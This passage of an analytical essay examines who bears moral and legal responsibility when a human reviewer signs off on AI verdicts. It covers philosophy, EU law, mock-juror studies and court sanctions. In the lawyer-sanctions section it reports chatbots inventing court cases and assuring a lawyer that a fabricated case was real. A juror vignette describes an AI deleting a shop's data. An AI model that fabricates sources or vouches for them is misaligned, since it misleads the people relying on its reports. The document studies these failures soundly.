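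Matthias argues that having a person check the machine's work doesn't close the gap. His example, in a footnote, is a system that diagnoses lung cancer. The system is meant for places with no expert, and if an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. The MASAI trial is a counterexample, because a radiologist read every woman's images and the AI still saved a lot of work. But Matthias's argument does apply to Ben's job. The agency uses an AI judge because people can't read every answer carefully, and having Ben approve all the verdicts doesn't change that.

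The rest of the argument is less convincing for AI judges. Many of them don't learn from the cases they grade and change only when the supplier updates them, so the agency can test each version before using it. It can't predict every verdict, but it can find out that about one in ten is wrong. Matthias seems too strict in saying that such statistics can't settle who is responsible, because they guarantee nothing about a particular case. A restaurant owner who knows that the kitchen poisons one customer in a hundred can't predict who will fall ill, but is still responsible for opening the restaurant.

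### Is there really a gap?

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who think they exist but are not very worrying, and those who are concerned about them.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* is sceptical of the supposed responsibility gap and distinguishes having nobody responsible from not knowing who is. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else hadn't checked them, and the designers had made mistakes too. Several people were responsible, but it is hard to work out each person's share, which philosophers call the *problem of many hands*. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed gap for AI is either this problem or a question about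 whether groups can be responsible as groups.

The chatbot case also has several candidates: the manager who set Ben's quota, the official who approved criteria that never mentioned dates, the supplier of the AI judge, and Ben himself. But the fact that they all contributed doesn't prove that any of them met both conditions. The supplier may have warned the agency that the judge misses omissions, and the manager may have reasonably believed that the warning had reached the reviewers. So this reply shows that a gap isn't inevitable, but gaps may still occur.

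Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. In Kiener's view, people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. The main example, from Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as nothing to do with him, and the parents are entitled to an explanation from him.

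Kiener supports this with an idea from John Gardner. If someone fails to do what they had reason to do, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The lorry driver can't undo the accident, but he can explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it. If an AI had been driving, engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users could all have had some part in the accident and a duty to guard against it.

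On this view, Ben owes the citizen an answer, and so do his manager and the supplier. Ben could say, "I had 58 seconds and no time to look up the rules," which would help by directing the citizen to the manager. But Kiener's account doesn't fully answer the original question. Matthias wanted to know whom it is fair to resent or censure, as well as who can explain what happened, and showing that someone is answerable without fault doesn't settle who is to blame. Some philosophers would reject even the starting example of the lorry driver. David Shoemaker, for instance, says the driver isn't answerable, because the accident didn't reflect his judgement.

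*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* is about whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by an AI simply by performing a speech act. A signature looks like such an act. By signing, Ben could plausibly commit himself to explaining the verdict or helping to correct it. But signing can't give him knowledge he lacked when he signed, so his signature alone doesn't make it fair to blame him.

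### Meaningful human control

Responsibility doesn't always require a person to approve each decision. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued this in 2018 in an account of *meaningful human control*, which they developed for autonomous weapons and extended to self-driving cars. They started from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for actions produced by a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. They applied this theory to whole systems of people and machines and arrived at two conditions for such control.

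*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. They illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It got its test photographs right, but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an AI judge might pass good answers because they are clearly worded. To test whether it tracks deadlines, the agency could delete the deadline from a good answer and see whether the verdict changes. Fox and colleagues ran a similar test with clinical notes, and their judges often failed it.

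*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the supplier's engineers know the judge misses omissions but think catching them is the reviewers' job, while the reviewers accept that job but believe the judge misses nothing. Nobody meets the condition, because no one person understands both things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and they agree that it creates a responsibility gap. They think better training and design can prevent it.

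Tracing also explains how responsibility can come from an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but is responsible for deciding to drink and drive. Similarly, Ben may be unable to catch an error in 58 seconds, but whoever decided that 58 seconds was enough may be responsible for the result.

This account gives the agency better questions to ask than who gave the final approval. But someone still has to decide which reasons the system should track, whose reasons those should be, and how reliably it must respond to them. Control also doesn't guarantee good results, since an agency that wanted to discourage claims could have complete control over a chatbot that hides deadlines.

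### When the nearest person takes the blame

After an accident, people often blame whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator serves as a *moral crumple zone* by taking the blame and so protecting the technology, despite having had little control over it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators switched off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct display of the relevant water level, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also known about a clogging problem for weeks and kept the reactor running. Early news reports focused on human error.

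Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over. They raised the plane's nose when they should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning came back, so the right action seemed to cause the problem. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

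Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but objects that designers and managers shared control of the system and did not receive their share of the blame. Elish's evidence is a few well-known accidents and the news coverage of them, so it can't show how often this happens. In one exception, the manufacturer got the blame after a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Investigators had spent months on that case before it became public, and the technicians had no way of seeing the fault.

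Ben is in a worse position than those technicians, because he could in principle have noticed the missing deadline. If the agency adds a link to the scheme's rules on his screen but doesn't give him time to open it, he will look more blameworthy but be no more able to catch the error.

### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to supervise an AI effectively.

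- *Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
- *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the risk and how to reduce it.
- *Self-control* is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. A job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander doesn't allow this.
- *Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly.

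Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible. Effective oversight therefore requires moral responsibility and fitting intentions. A racist who overrides a university's admissions AI to reject people of colour is responsible for the outcome but not an effective safeguard. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that more satisfying oversight jobs could make fitting intentions more likely.

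If this is right, the agency can't present Ben as a safeguard while denying him the time and information that would make him responsible. Read literally, however, the definition also excuses Carla if she has 48 minutes and never opens the answer, because she then lacks the necessary knowledge. Under the drunk-driver argument, she is still responsible because she chose not to look.

Sterz and colleagues also list working conditions that help or hinder oversight, and accountability can do both. If reviewers have to file a report whenever they override the AI, they may think harder, or they may stop overriding it. The agency could avoid encouraging acceptance by asking reviewers to explain a random sample of their decisions, whether or not they agreed with the AI.

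### Feeling responsible and being responsible

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how much choice people need to feel responsible. They had 274 people supervise simulated delivery drones through ten emergencies, such as bad weather, a broken propeller or an obstacle. Participants watched a 40-second video of each flight, with the emergency starting ten seconds before the end. They then had up to seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing immediately.

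Every participant saw six actions. One group could select any of them. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out some actions, leaving four, two or one to choose from. Participants could also reject every action. In each of the first nine emergencies, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that they, the system and its developer were each responsible for that crash.

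People with one option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups didn't reliably differ from each other. People with one option also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less well. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ between groups. The paper's summary also reports no difference in ratings of the system's responsibility, but its detailed results show a difference between people with one option and people with six.

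Only the one-option group was reliably more accurate in the first nine emergencies. That is unsurprising, because they could go wrong only by rejecting the right action or running out of time. It is more surprising that people with two options did no better than people with six. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, offers a likely explanation. The wrong actions that the AI left available were the ones people had chosen most often in a previous study, so it mainly removed mistakes that few people would have made. But a more detailed analysis in that paper suggests that people with six options started about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two, and that the gap had nearly closed by the ninth emergency.

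People given only one option, and therefore no choice, found the task less meaningful than people given two or six, and this difference grew during the session.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But the crash that participants rated, in the tenth emergency, was one that nobody could have prevented. If moral responsibility requires control over the outcome, none of the 274 participants was morally responsible for the crash, however many buttons they could press. Those with two or more options still felt more responsible than those with fewer. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, and this result suggests that such choices could make people feel more responsible for outcomes they can't change.

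A reviewer's feelings are therefore poor evidence of whether the reviewer is responsible. Carla might feel guilty about an error she could not have found, while Ben might feel nothing about answers he chose not to read. The ratings are also ambiguous. Participants held the AI about as responsible as its developer, which Faas and colleagues take as a sign that they treated it as a moral agent. But someone who agrees that "the system was responsible for the crash" may only mean that it caused the crash, as a storm might.

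The experiment also can't show what happens when an AI removes the right action and leaves a wrong one. An AI judge that is wrong 10% of the time would sometimes do this. If the reviewer could only click "approve", the result would be no more accurate than the AI, and the signature would add no check and little responsibility. The participants were crowdworkers supervising simulated drones, and professionals who sign off on real people's benefits might react differently.

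### The five arrangements

How people and AI divide the work affects whether the person who signs can meet both conditions.

| Arrangement | Does the signer have control? | Does the signer know enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The person checks the AI's verdict | Yes, if rejections count and there is time to make them | Only if the person examines the output as well as the verdict |
| The AI advises before the person decides | Yes, because there is no verdict until the person gives one | It depends on whether the person reads beyond the advice |
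| Both judge independently | Over their own verdict, but a rule may decide the final one | Usually, for their own verdict |
| People write the criteria and the AI applies them | Over the standard and whether to use the AI, but not over each case | About the criteria and the error rate, but not about each case |
| The AI comments on a person's review | Yes, because the person can ignore the comments | Usually, if the person reviewed the output carefully first |

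The fifth arrangement makes it easiest to hold the signer responsible, because the signer has already examined the output and formed a view. Independent judgement makes it almost as easy, but the way the verdicts are combined matters. If two AI judges outvote Carla and pass an answer she failed, she isn't responsible for the pass. The official who chose the voting rule is more likely to be responsible.

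When the person checks the AI's verdict, both conditions depend on the workload, so Ben and Carla can follow the same written procedure but bear very different responsibility. When the AI advises, the person formally makes the decision but may not realise what the advice has left out. For example, if the AI's summary of an answer omits the deadline, the person may pass an answer they would have failed had they read it in full.

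When people write the criteria and the AI applies them, the person who signs off cannot take ordinary responsibility for each verdict, but an official can still be responsible for adopting the procedure. If tests show that the AI wrongly passes 9% of answers, an official who accepts that rate knows that some citizens will get bad advice and can decide whether the benefits justify it. Putting a reviewer's name on each answer as if that person had read it would be misleading.

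### Does it help to trace every criterion to a person?

Dietz's nugget procedure links every criterion to something an expert did. This record gives a citizen or a manager someone to ask, which is valuable under Kiener's account. But it does not establish that a person is responsible for every verdict, because it shows where a criterion came from, while the tracing condition in meaningful human control concerns what somebody understood.

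Suppose an expert requires every answer to state the application deadline, and the AI judge accepts "apply soon" as meeting that requirement. The criterion was sound, and the expert may never have seen the verdict. The expert is responsible for the error only if they had reason to expect such mistakes and the power to prevent them. If the AI rewrites the expert's note and the expert clicks "accept" without reading the new version, their approval will be on record even though they exercised little judgement.

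Omissions are even harder to trace to a person. If nobody wrote a criterion about deadlines, there is no highlighted passage or edited question to start from. Someone may still be responsible for leaving it out, but the agency can't identify that person from a list of the existing criteria.

Each criterion doesn't strictly need a human author either. An official who reads a list written by an AI, tests it on real answers and has the power to change it may be more responsible for the results than an expert who wrote one of the criteria months earlier. The agency should therefore also record who approved the list as complete, what they had read, and which of the AI's known faults they had been told about. That person would then have the job of asking what is missing, and could fairly take some of the blame for not asking.

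## Whom do laws, courts and jurors hold responsible?

A citizen who lost a benefit because the chatbot left out a deadline may want compensation as well as an explanation. The citizen can get compensation only from someone who broke a legal duty or who is liable without being at fault. The EU's AI rules impose duties on the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that use them, but almost none on the person who checks the output. Jurors and judges nevertheless often hold that person responsible.

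### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. The company that develops a system is its *provider*, and the organisation that uses it is its *deployer*. In the chatbot case, the supplier of the AI judge is a provider, the agency is a deployer, and Ben and Carla are neither.

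Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much, a tendency known as *automation bias*
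- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

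The automation bias clause is weaker than it looks, because people can know about the bias and still give in to it. Many raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study did so despite a warning. Providers' compliance is also hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers recognise their own bias.

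The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. If the AI judge were a high-risk system, the agency would struggle to argue that 58 seconds per answer was enough support for Ben. But the Act sets no minimum time, so a court would have to decide.

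Deployers must also keep the system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months. That minimum could be too short for the citizen, whose claim may fail after the six months have passed.

The division of duties doesn't match the causes of over-reliance very well. The supplier decides whether the screen shows the AI's score before the answer, and the agency decides how many answers Ben has to review. Either decision can make him over-rely on the AI, so the supplier and the agency can each blame the other's decision.

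### Which duties apply in December 2026

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply yet, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone its high-risk rules. The amending regulation is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, and rules on AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
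| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency, such as telling people they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI that makes non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

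Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready. A high-risk system in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. But according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

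An EU agency with a chatbot must therefore already tell citizens that they are talking to an AI. It will probably never have to meet Article 14 for an AI judge that only grades general advice, because neither the chatbot nor the judge decides anyone's eligibility. Article 14 could apply to a system that scored citizens' claims.

### When a score is already the decision

An older law already covers some of those systems. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Organisations can make such decisions only in certain circumstances, such as when the person consents. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* explains that lawyers had long worried about the word "solely", because an organisation might escape the rule by having an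 employee approve whatever the computer recommended.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A consumer who had been refused credit based on such a score asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and wanted the data erased, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. SCHUFA argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

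The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that this means the credit agency has to comply with Article 22, not just the lender. Otherwise SCHUFA could have avoided the rule because it didn't make the final decision, and the lender could have avoided it because it didn't calculate the score.

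Suppose the agency bought scores for benefit claims from an outside company and its officials changed only 3% of them, as officials in Catalonia do with RisCanvi's ratings. A claimant could plausibly argue that the score was the decision. But the ruling sets no numerical threshold, and a low rate of changes could also mean that the scores were good. The claimant's case would be stronger if logs showed that officials approved each score within seconds. If the officials read the whole file first, as Carla would, the agency could reply that a person had made the decision.

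The ruling doesn't help the citizen in the original example, because a general answer about a scheme isn't a decision about a particular person. Article 22 might also change, because the European Commission has proposed loosening it. However, *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reports that a draft compromise among the member states dropped the idea.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

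In the 2022 paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued that rules like these can do harm. Green examined 41 policies. Some banned decisions made solely by computer, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them assumed that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and Green argued that the evidence is against this. People often follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the result worse.

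If that is right, oversight rules also let an agency use an unreliable algorithm that it might otherwise have had to abandon, because the agency can answer concerns by pointing to the official who checks it. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on that official rather than on the agency or the vendor, which makes the official what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Green would replace human oversight with *institutional oversight*. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any human oversight it planned would work. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could reject it. Utah's staged approval of AI prescriptions has some of these features, but the state set the conditions by agreement with the company, without a public vote.

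Green's proposal would allow oversight that an agency had shown to work, so it is largely unaffected by the objection that Green's evidence comes mostly from badly designed oversight. The objection is still fair about what people can do. Reviewers may do better when they form a first verdict, have enough time and see evidence instead of conclusions, and radiologists in the MASAI trial worked well with an AI.

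The AI Act doesn't rely on human oversight alone. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to protect against risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, including risk management and testing, have been applied. But the Act doesn't require an agency to show that its own reviewers catch errors, which is the part of Green's proposal that would have helped Ben.

The most serious worry about institutional oversight is that it could also become a formality. A committee that has only an afternoon to approve a long technical file is in much the same position as Ben, and its approval may be out of date after the next model update. The legal scholar Johann Laux suggested in 2023 that institutions should treat overseers with organised distrust, through measures such as limited terms, collective decisions and written reasons. Humans would still oversee the system, but somebody would check their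 work. Neither proposal seems to have been properly tested. Green's is still the better starting point for the agency, because a test with planted errors would cost little and would show whether its reviewers are a safeguard.

### Making the software company pay

The AI Act sets out what companies must do, but it doesn't entitle the people they harm to compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires manufacturers to compensate people for some kinds of harm from defective products, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that this includes cloud services and that AI providers count as manufacturers.

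An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. That would be hard with an AI whose workings nobody can trace, so the directive makes it easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the company fails to do so. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the injured person shows that it is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

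A human reviewer's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. If a defective AI marks a scan as clear, a radiologist carelessly agrees, and the patient's cancer spreads, the manufacturer can't deduct the radiologist's share from the patient's compensation. National law may let the manufacturer recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards. The patient's own fault, such as ignoring a letter about a follow-up scan, can reduce or eliminate the compensation.

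A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so one wrong verdict doesn't prove that an AI was defective. An AI that misses 5% of cancers might meet that standard if radiologists miss more. Even if the AI was defective, the manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

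The citizen who missed the deadline would probably get nothing from the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work, but not the loss of a benefit. The citizen would have to rely on national law, and that is unlikely to change soon. A separate AI Liability Directive was meant to fill some of these gaps, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026).

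An agency that builds its own AI judge can also count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A company can't use its contract to exclude liability to an injured person.

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In June, only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft law by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In the UK, the Law Commission has proposed that software and AI should count as products too, but its consultation runs until January 2027.

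### How mock jurors divide the fault

In the United States, juries often decide how much each party was at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on how juries might do this when the harm involves generative AI. The researchers gave each of 199 US adults with university degrees two of four invented cases. In every case, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the AI's user and the company that had developed and deployed the AI.

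Participants first divided the fault, in percentages, between the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. They then learned that an AI isn't a legal person and can't be at fault in law, so they had to divide the fault again among the other three. The table shows roughly how they did so. The figures marked "about" are the ones the researchers designed the stories to suggest, and the participants' averages closely matched them.

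| Case | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer in distress, and a scammer uses one to trick the influencer's husband | About 20% | About 0% | About 80% |
| A man with a kidney condition follows a friend's diet advice, some of it from an AI, and ignores the AI's warning to see a doctor | 64% | Usually 0% | Most of the rest |
| An editor uploads an author's manuscript to an AI, which later reveals it to strangers | About 10% | About 45% | About 45% |
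| An AI with a neighbour's password deletes a shop's data from a shared server | 41% | Part of the remaining 59% | Part of the remaining 59% |

In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They did so more often when the deployer had contributed to the harm. Nguyen and colleagues examined where that fault went when participants could no longer assign it to the AI. Suppose a juror first assigns 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the deployer answers for its AI, the deployer's share should rise to 55% and the other two should stay the same. The researchers call any of the AI's 15 points that go to the victim or the user *blame leakage*.

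By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had given the AI some fault, or 73%. But jurors may simply have scaled up the three remaining shares in proportion, to about 12%, 47% and 41% in the example. When the researchers allowed for this, blame leaked in only 27% of cases. The lower figure is better evidence that jurors shift blame towards victims and users, but it may still be too high because the study had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without learning anything new. Some people would have changed their answers anyway.

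The experiment also tested *liability cliffs*, points where a small change in fault makes a large difference to who pays. In some states, a victim who is 49% at fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $51,000, but a victim who is 50% at fault gets nothing. A few states give nothing to a victim with any fault.

Thresholds also affect how much defendants pay. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and is 10% at fault, the deployer is 20% at fault and the user 70%, and the user has no money. If each defendant pays only its own share, the victim gets $20,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect both defendants' shares, $90,000, from the deployer. A deployer with only 1% of the fault may therefore have to pay almost everything, while one with no fault pays nothing. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault.

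Jurors who dislike these results could adjust their percentages to avoid them. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by explaining one of four cliffs to some participants and rules without cliffs to the others. Everyone then divided the fault again while a calculator showed who would pay what. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a cliff that the participant had learned about, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Explaining a cliff had no reliable effect for any of the four individually, but across all four it made a result in the victim's favour 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

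The few who moved a share of fault across a threshold rarely admitted why. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51% by assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, which the story never mentioned.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that US states could safely apply joint and several liability to anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, because jurors wouldn't invent fault to make a rich company pay. That may be too confident, because participants saw their earlier answers before each new round, which encourages consistency, and didn't have to discuss the case with other jurors or look at a real victim. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Best and Donohue's study of real verdicts, in which juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of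 the fault if that would have left the victim with nothing, though other differences between states could explain the pattern. The proposal also wouldn't help when blame shifts to the victim, as it did in 40 of the 97 verdicts.

None of the four cases involved someone whose job was to check an AI's judgement. The closest was the case of the editor who handed the work to an AI instead of reading the manuscript. Jurors assigned the editor and the company about equal fault.

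### Radiologists who overrule the AI

Other experiments have tested how jurors treat a professional who disagrees with an AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues described a malpractice case to 1,334 US adults. The patient was suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient.

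| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% | 65% |
| It missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| It flagged the problem, and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants were much more likely to blame a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI. Blame did not reliably decrease when the AI had made the same mistake.

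This gives radiologists a reason to follow the AI even when they think it is wrong. Suppose a radiologist sees 100 flags that look like false alarms, and 95 of them are. Dismissing them all spares 95 patients unnecessary tests but misses five real problems, and each of those five patients would have a stronger case than if there had been no AI. Accepting them all avoids those five lawsuits, and few patients sue over an extra scan that finds nothing. Accepting every flag is therefore legally safer for the radiologist but worse for most of the patients, and the hospital no longer gets the second opinion it is paying for.

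Jurors judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When told that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, 49% sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case, compared with 73% without that information. The difference was much smaller in the cancer case. A hospital's data on its AI's false alarms can therefore also be used as evidence in its radiologists' defence.

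The order of work may matter too. In a later experiment by the same group, about three quarters of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the images only once, with the AI's result displayed. Just over half did when the radiologist had first read them without the AI. Recording a verdict before seeing the AI's result may therefore protect the person who gives it, as well as help an agency detect anchoring.

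The same incentive exists outside radiology. In a 2021 study by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2,000 US adults judged a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice about a drug dose. When the AI recommended the standard treatment, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more reasonable than those who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not give doctors a similar advantage.

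All these participants read short descriptions alone. A real jury would hear experts explain what a competent radiologist would have done, and many claims settle before trial. But doctors and their insurers must guess how a jury would react, so even a mistaken belief that overruling the AI is legally risky could change how they work.

### Lawyers who don't check

Lawyers face the opposite pressure, because judges have punished them for trusting AI too much. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and it invented court decisions. The lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered that it was. A colleague signed the court filing without reading any of the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool wasn't improper, but that lawyers have to make sure their filings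 are accurate.

In US federal courts, a lawyer's signature certifies that the legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. Judges have made clear that a lawyer can't delegate this duty to an AI or a colleague. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), eight of the nine cases cited in a filing didn't exist. One lawyer had drafted the filing with an AI tool, and the judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. Two other lawyers, who hadn't read the filing but whose signatures were on it, had to pay $1,000 each.

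A check by another AI doesn't satisfy a lawyer's duty to verify citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California lawyer used ChatGPT to improve a draft, then checked the result for errors with other AI programs. Twenty-one of the 23 quotations from court decisions in the opening brief were invented. The appeal court fined the lawyer $10,000 and said that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. It refused to award costs to the other side, whose lawyers hadn't noticed the invented quotations.

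English judges also hold lawyers responsible for checking research done with AI. In 2025, the High Court considered a claim against a Qatari bank in which 18 of the 45 cited cases didn't exist. The solicitor had relied on research the client had done with AI. The court warned that lawyers who don't check such research against authoritative sources risk referral to their regulator and, in serious cases, proceedings for contempt of court. It also placed responsibility on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers, whom it expected to take practical steps to prevent such failures.

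Penalties have become harsher as the cases have multiplied. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines weren't working. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

This strictness seems fair because a lawyer can find out in a minute or two whether a case exists. Lawyers who sign also usually control how long they spend checking. A radiologist can't look up whether a shadow is a tumour, and Ben can't give himself more than 58 seconds. A court that applied the lawyers' standard to Ben would punish him for a decision his manager made.

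### Who ends up bearing the loss?

The signer most reliably pays a penalty when the duty is personal and checking is easy, as it is for lawyers. Even then, a fine paid to the court does not compensate a client whose case has suffered, who would have to sue the lawyer.

When the person who signs is an employee, the law in many countries holds the employer liable for that person's mistakes at work. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. If Ben were careless, the agency would probably pay in the same way, though he might still lose his job.

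Deployers can also be liable when no employee has checked the AI's output. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Whether a public agency would have to compensate someone it misinformed in a similar way depends on national law, and some countries make it harder to sue the government than a company.

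| Harm | Who is most likely to pay | When the injured person bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer files invented cases | The lawyer, and sometimes the firm | If a client's case suffers and the client doesn't sue the lawyer |
| A US radiologist overrules a correct AI | The radiologist's insurer or the hospital | If the jury finds that the radiologist took reasonable care |
| A defective medical AI injures a patient in the EU, under the new directive | The manufacturer, even if a doctor was careless too | If the AI met the expected standard and nobody was negligent |
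| Someone's careless use of generative AI harms another person in the US | The user, the deployer or both | If the victim's share of the fault is too high, or the user can't pay |
| A chatbot's incomplete advice costs a citizen a benefit | The agency, if national law allows it | If the citizen can't prove fault, or the law doesn't cover purely financial losses |

Some states are now writing into law how companies divide responsibility. Nguyen and colleagues report that Colorado will require courts in certain discrimination cases to divide fault between the developers and deployers of automated decision systems, according to how much each was to blame. The rule, which takes effect in January 2027, doesn't mention the reviewer, which makes it harder for either company to shift blame onto someone like Ben.

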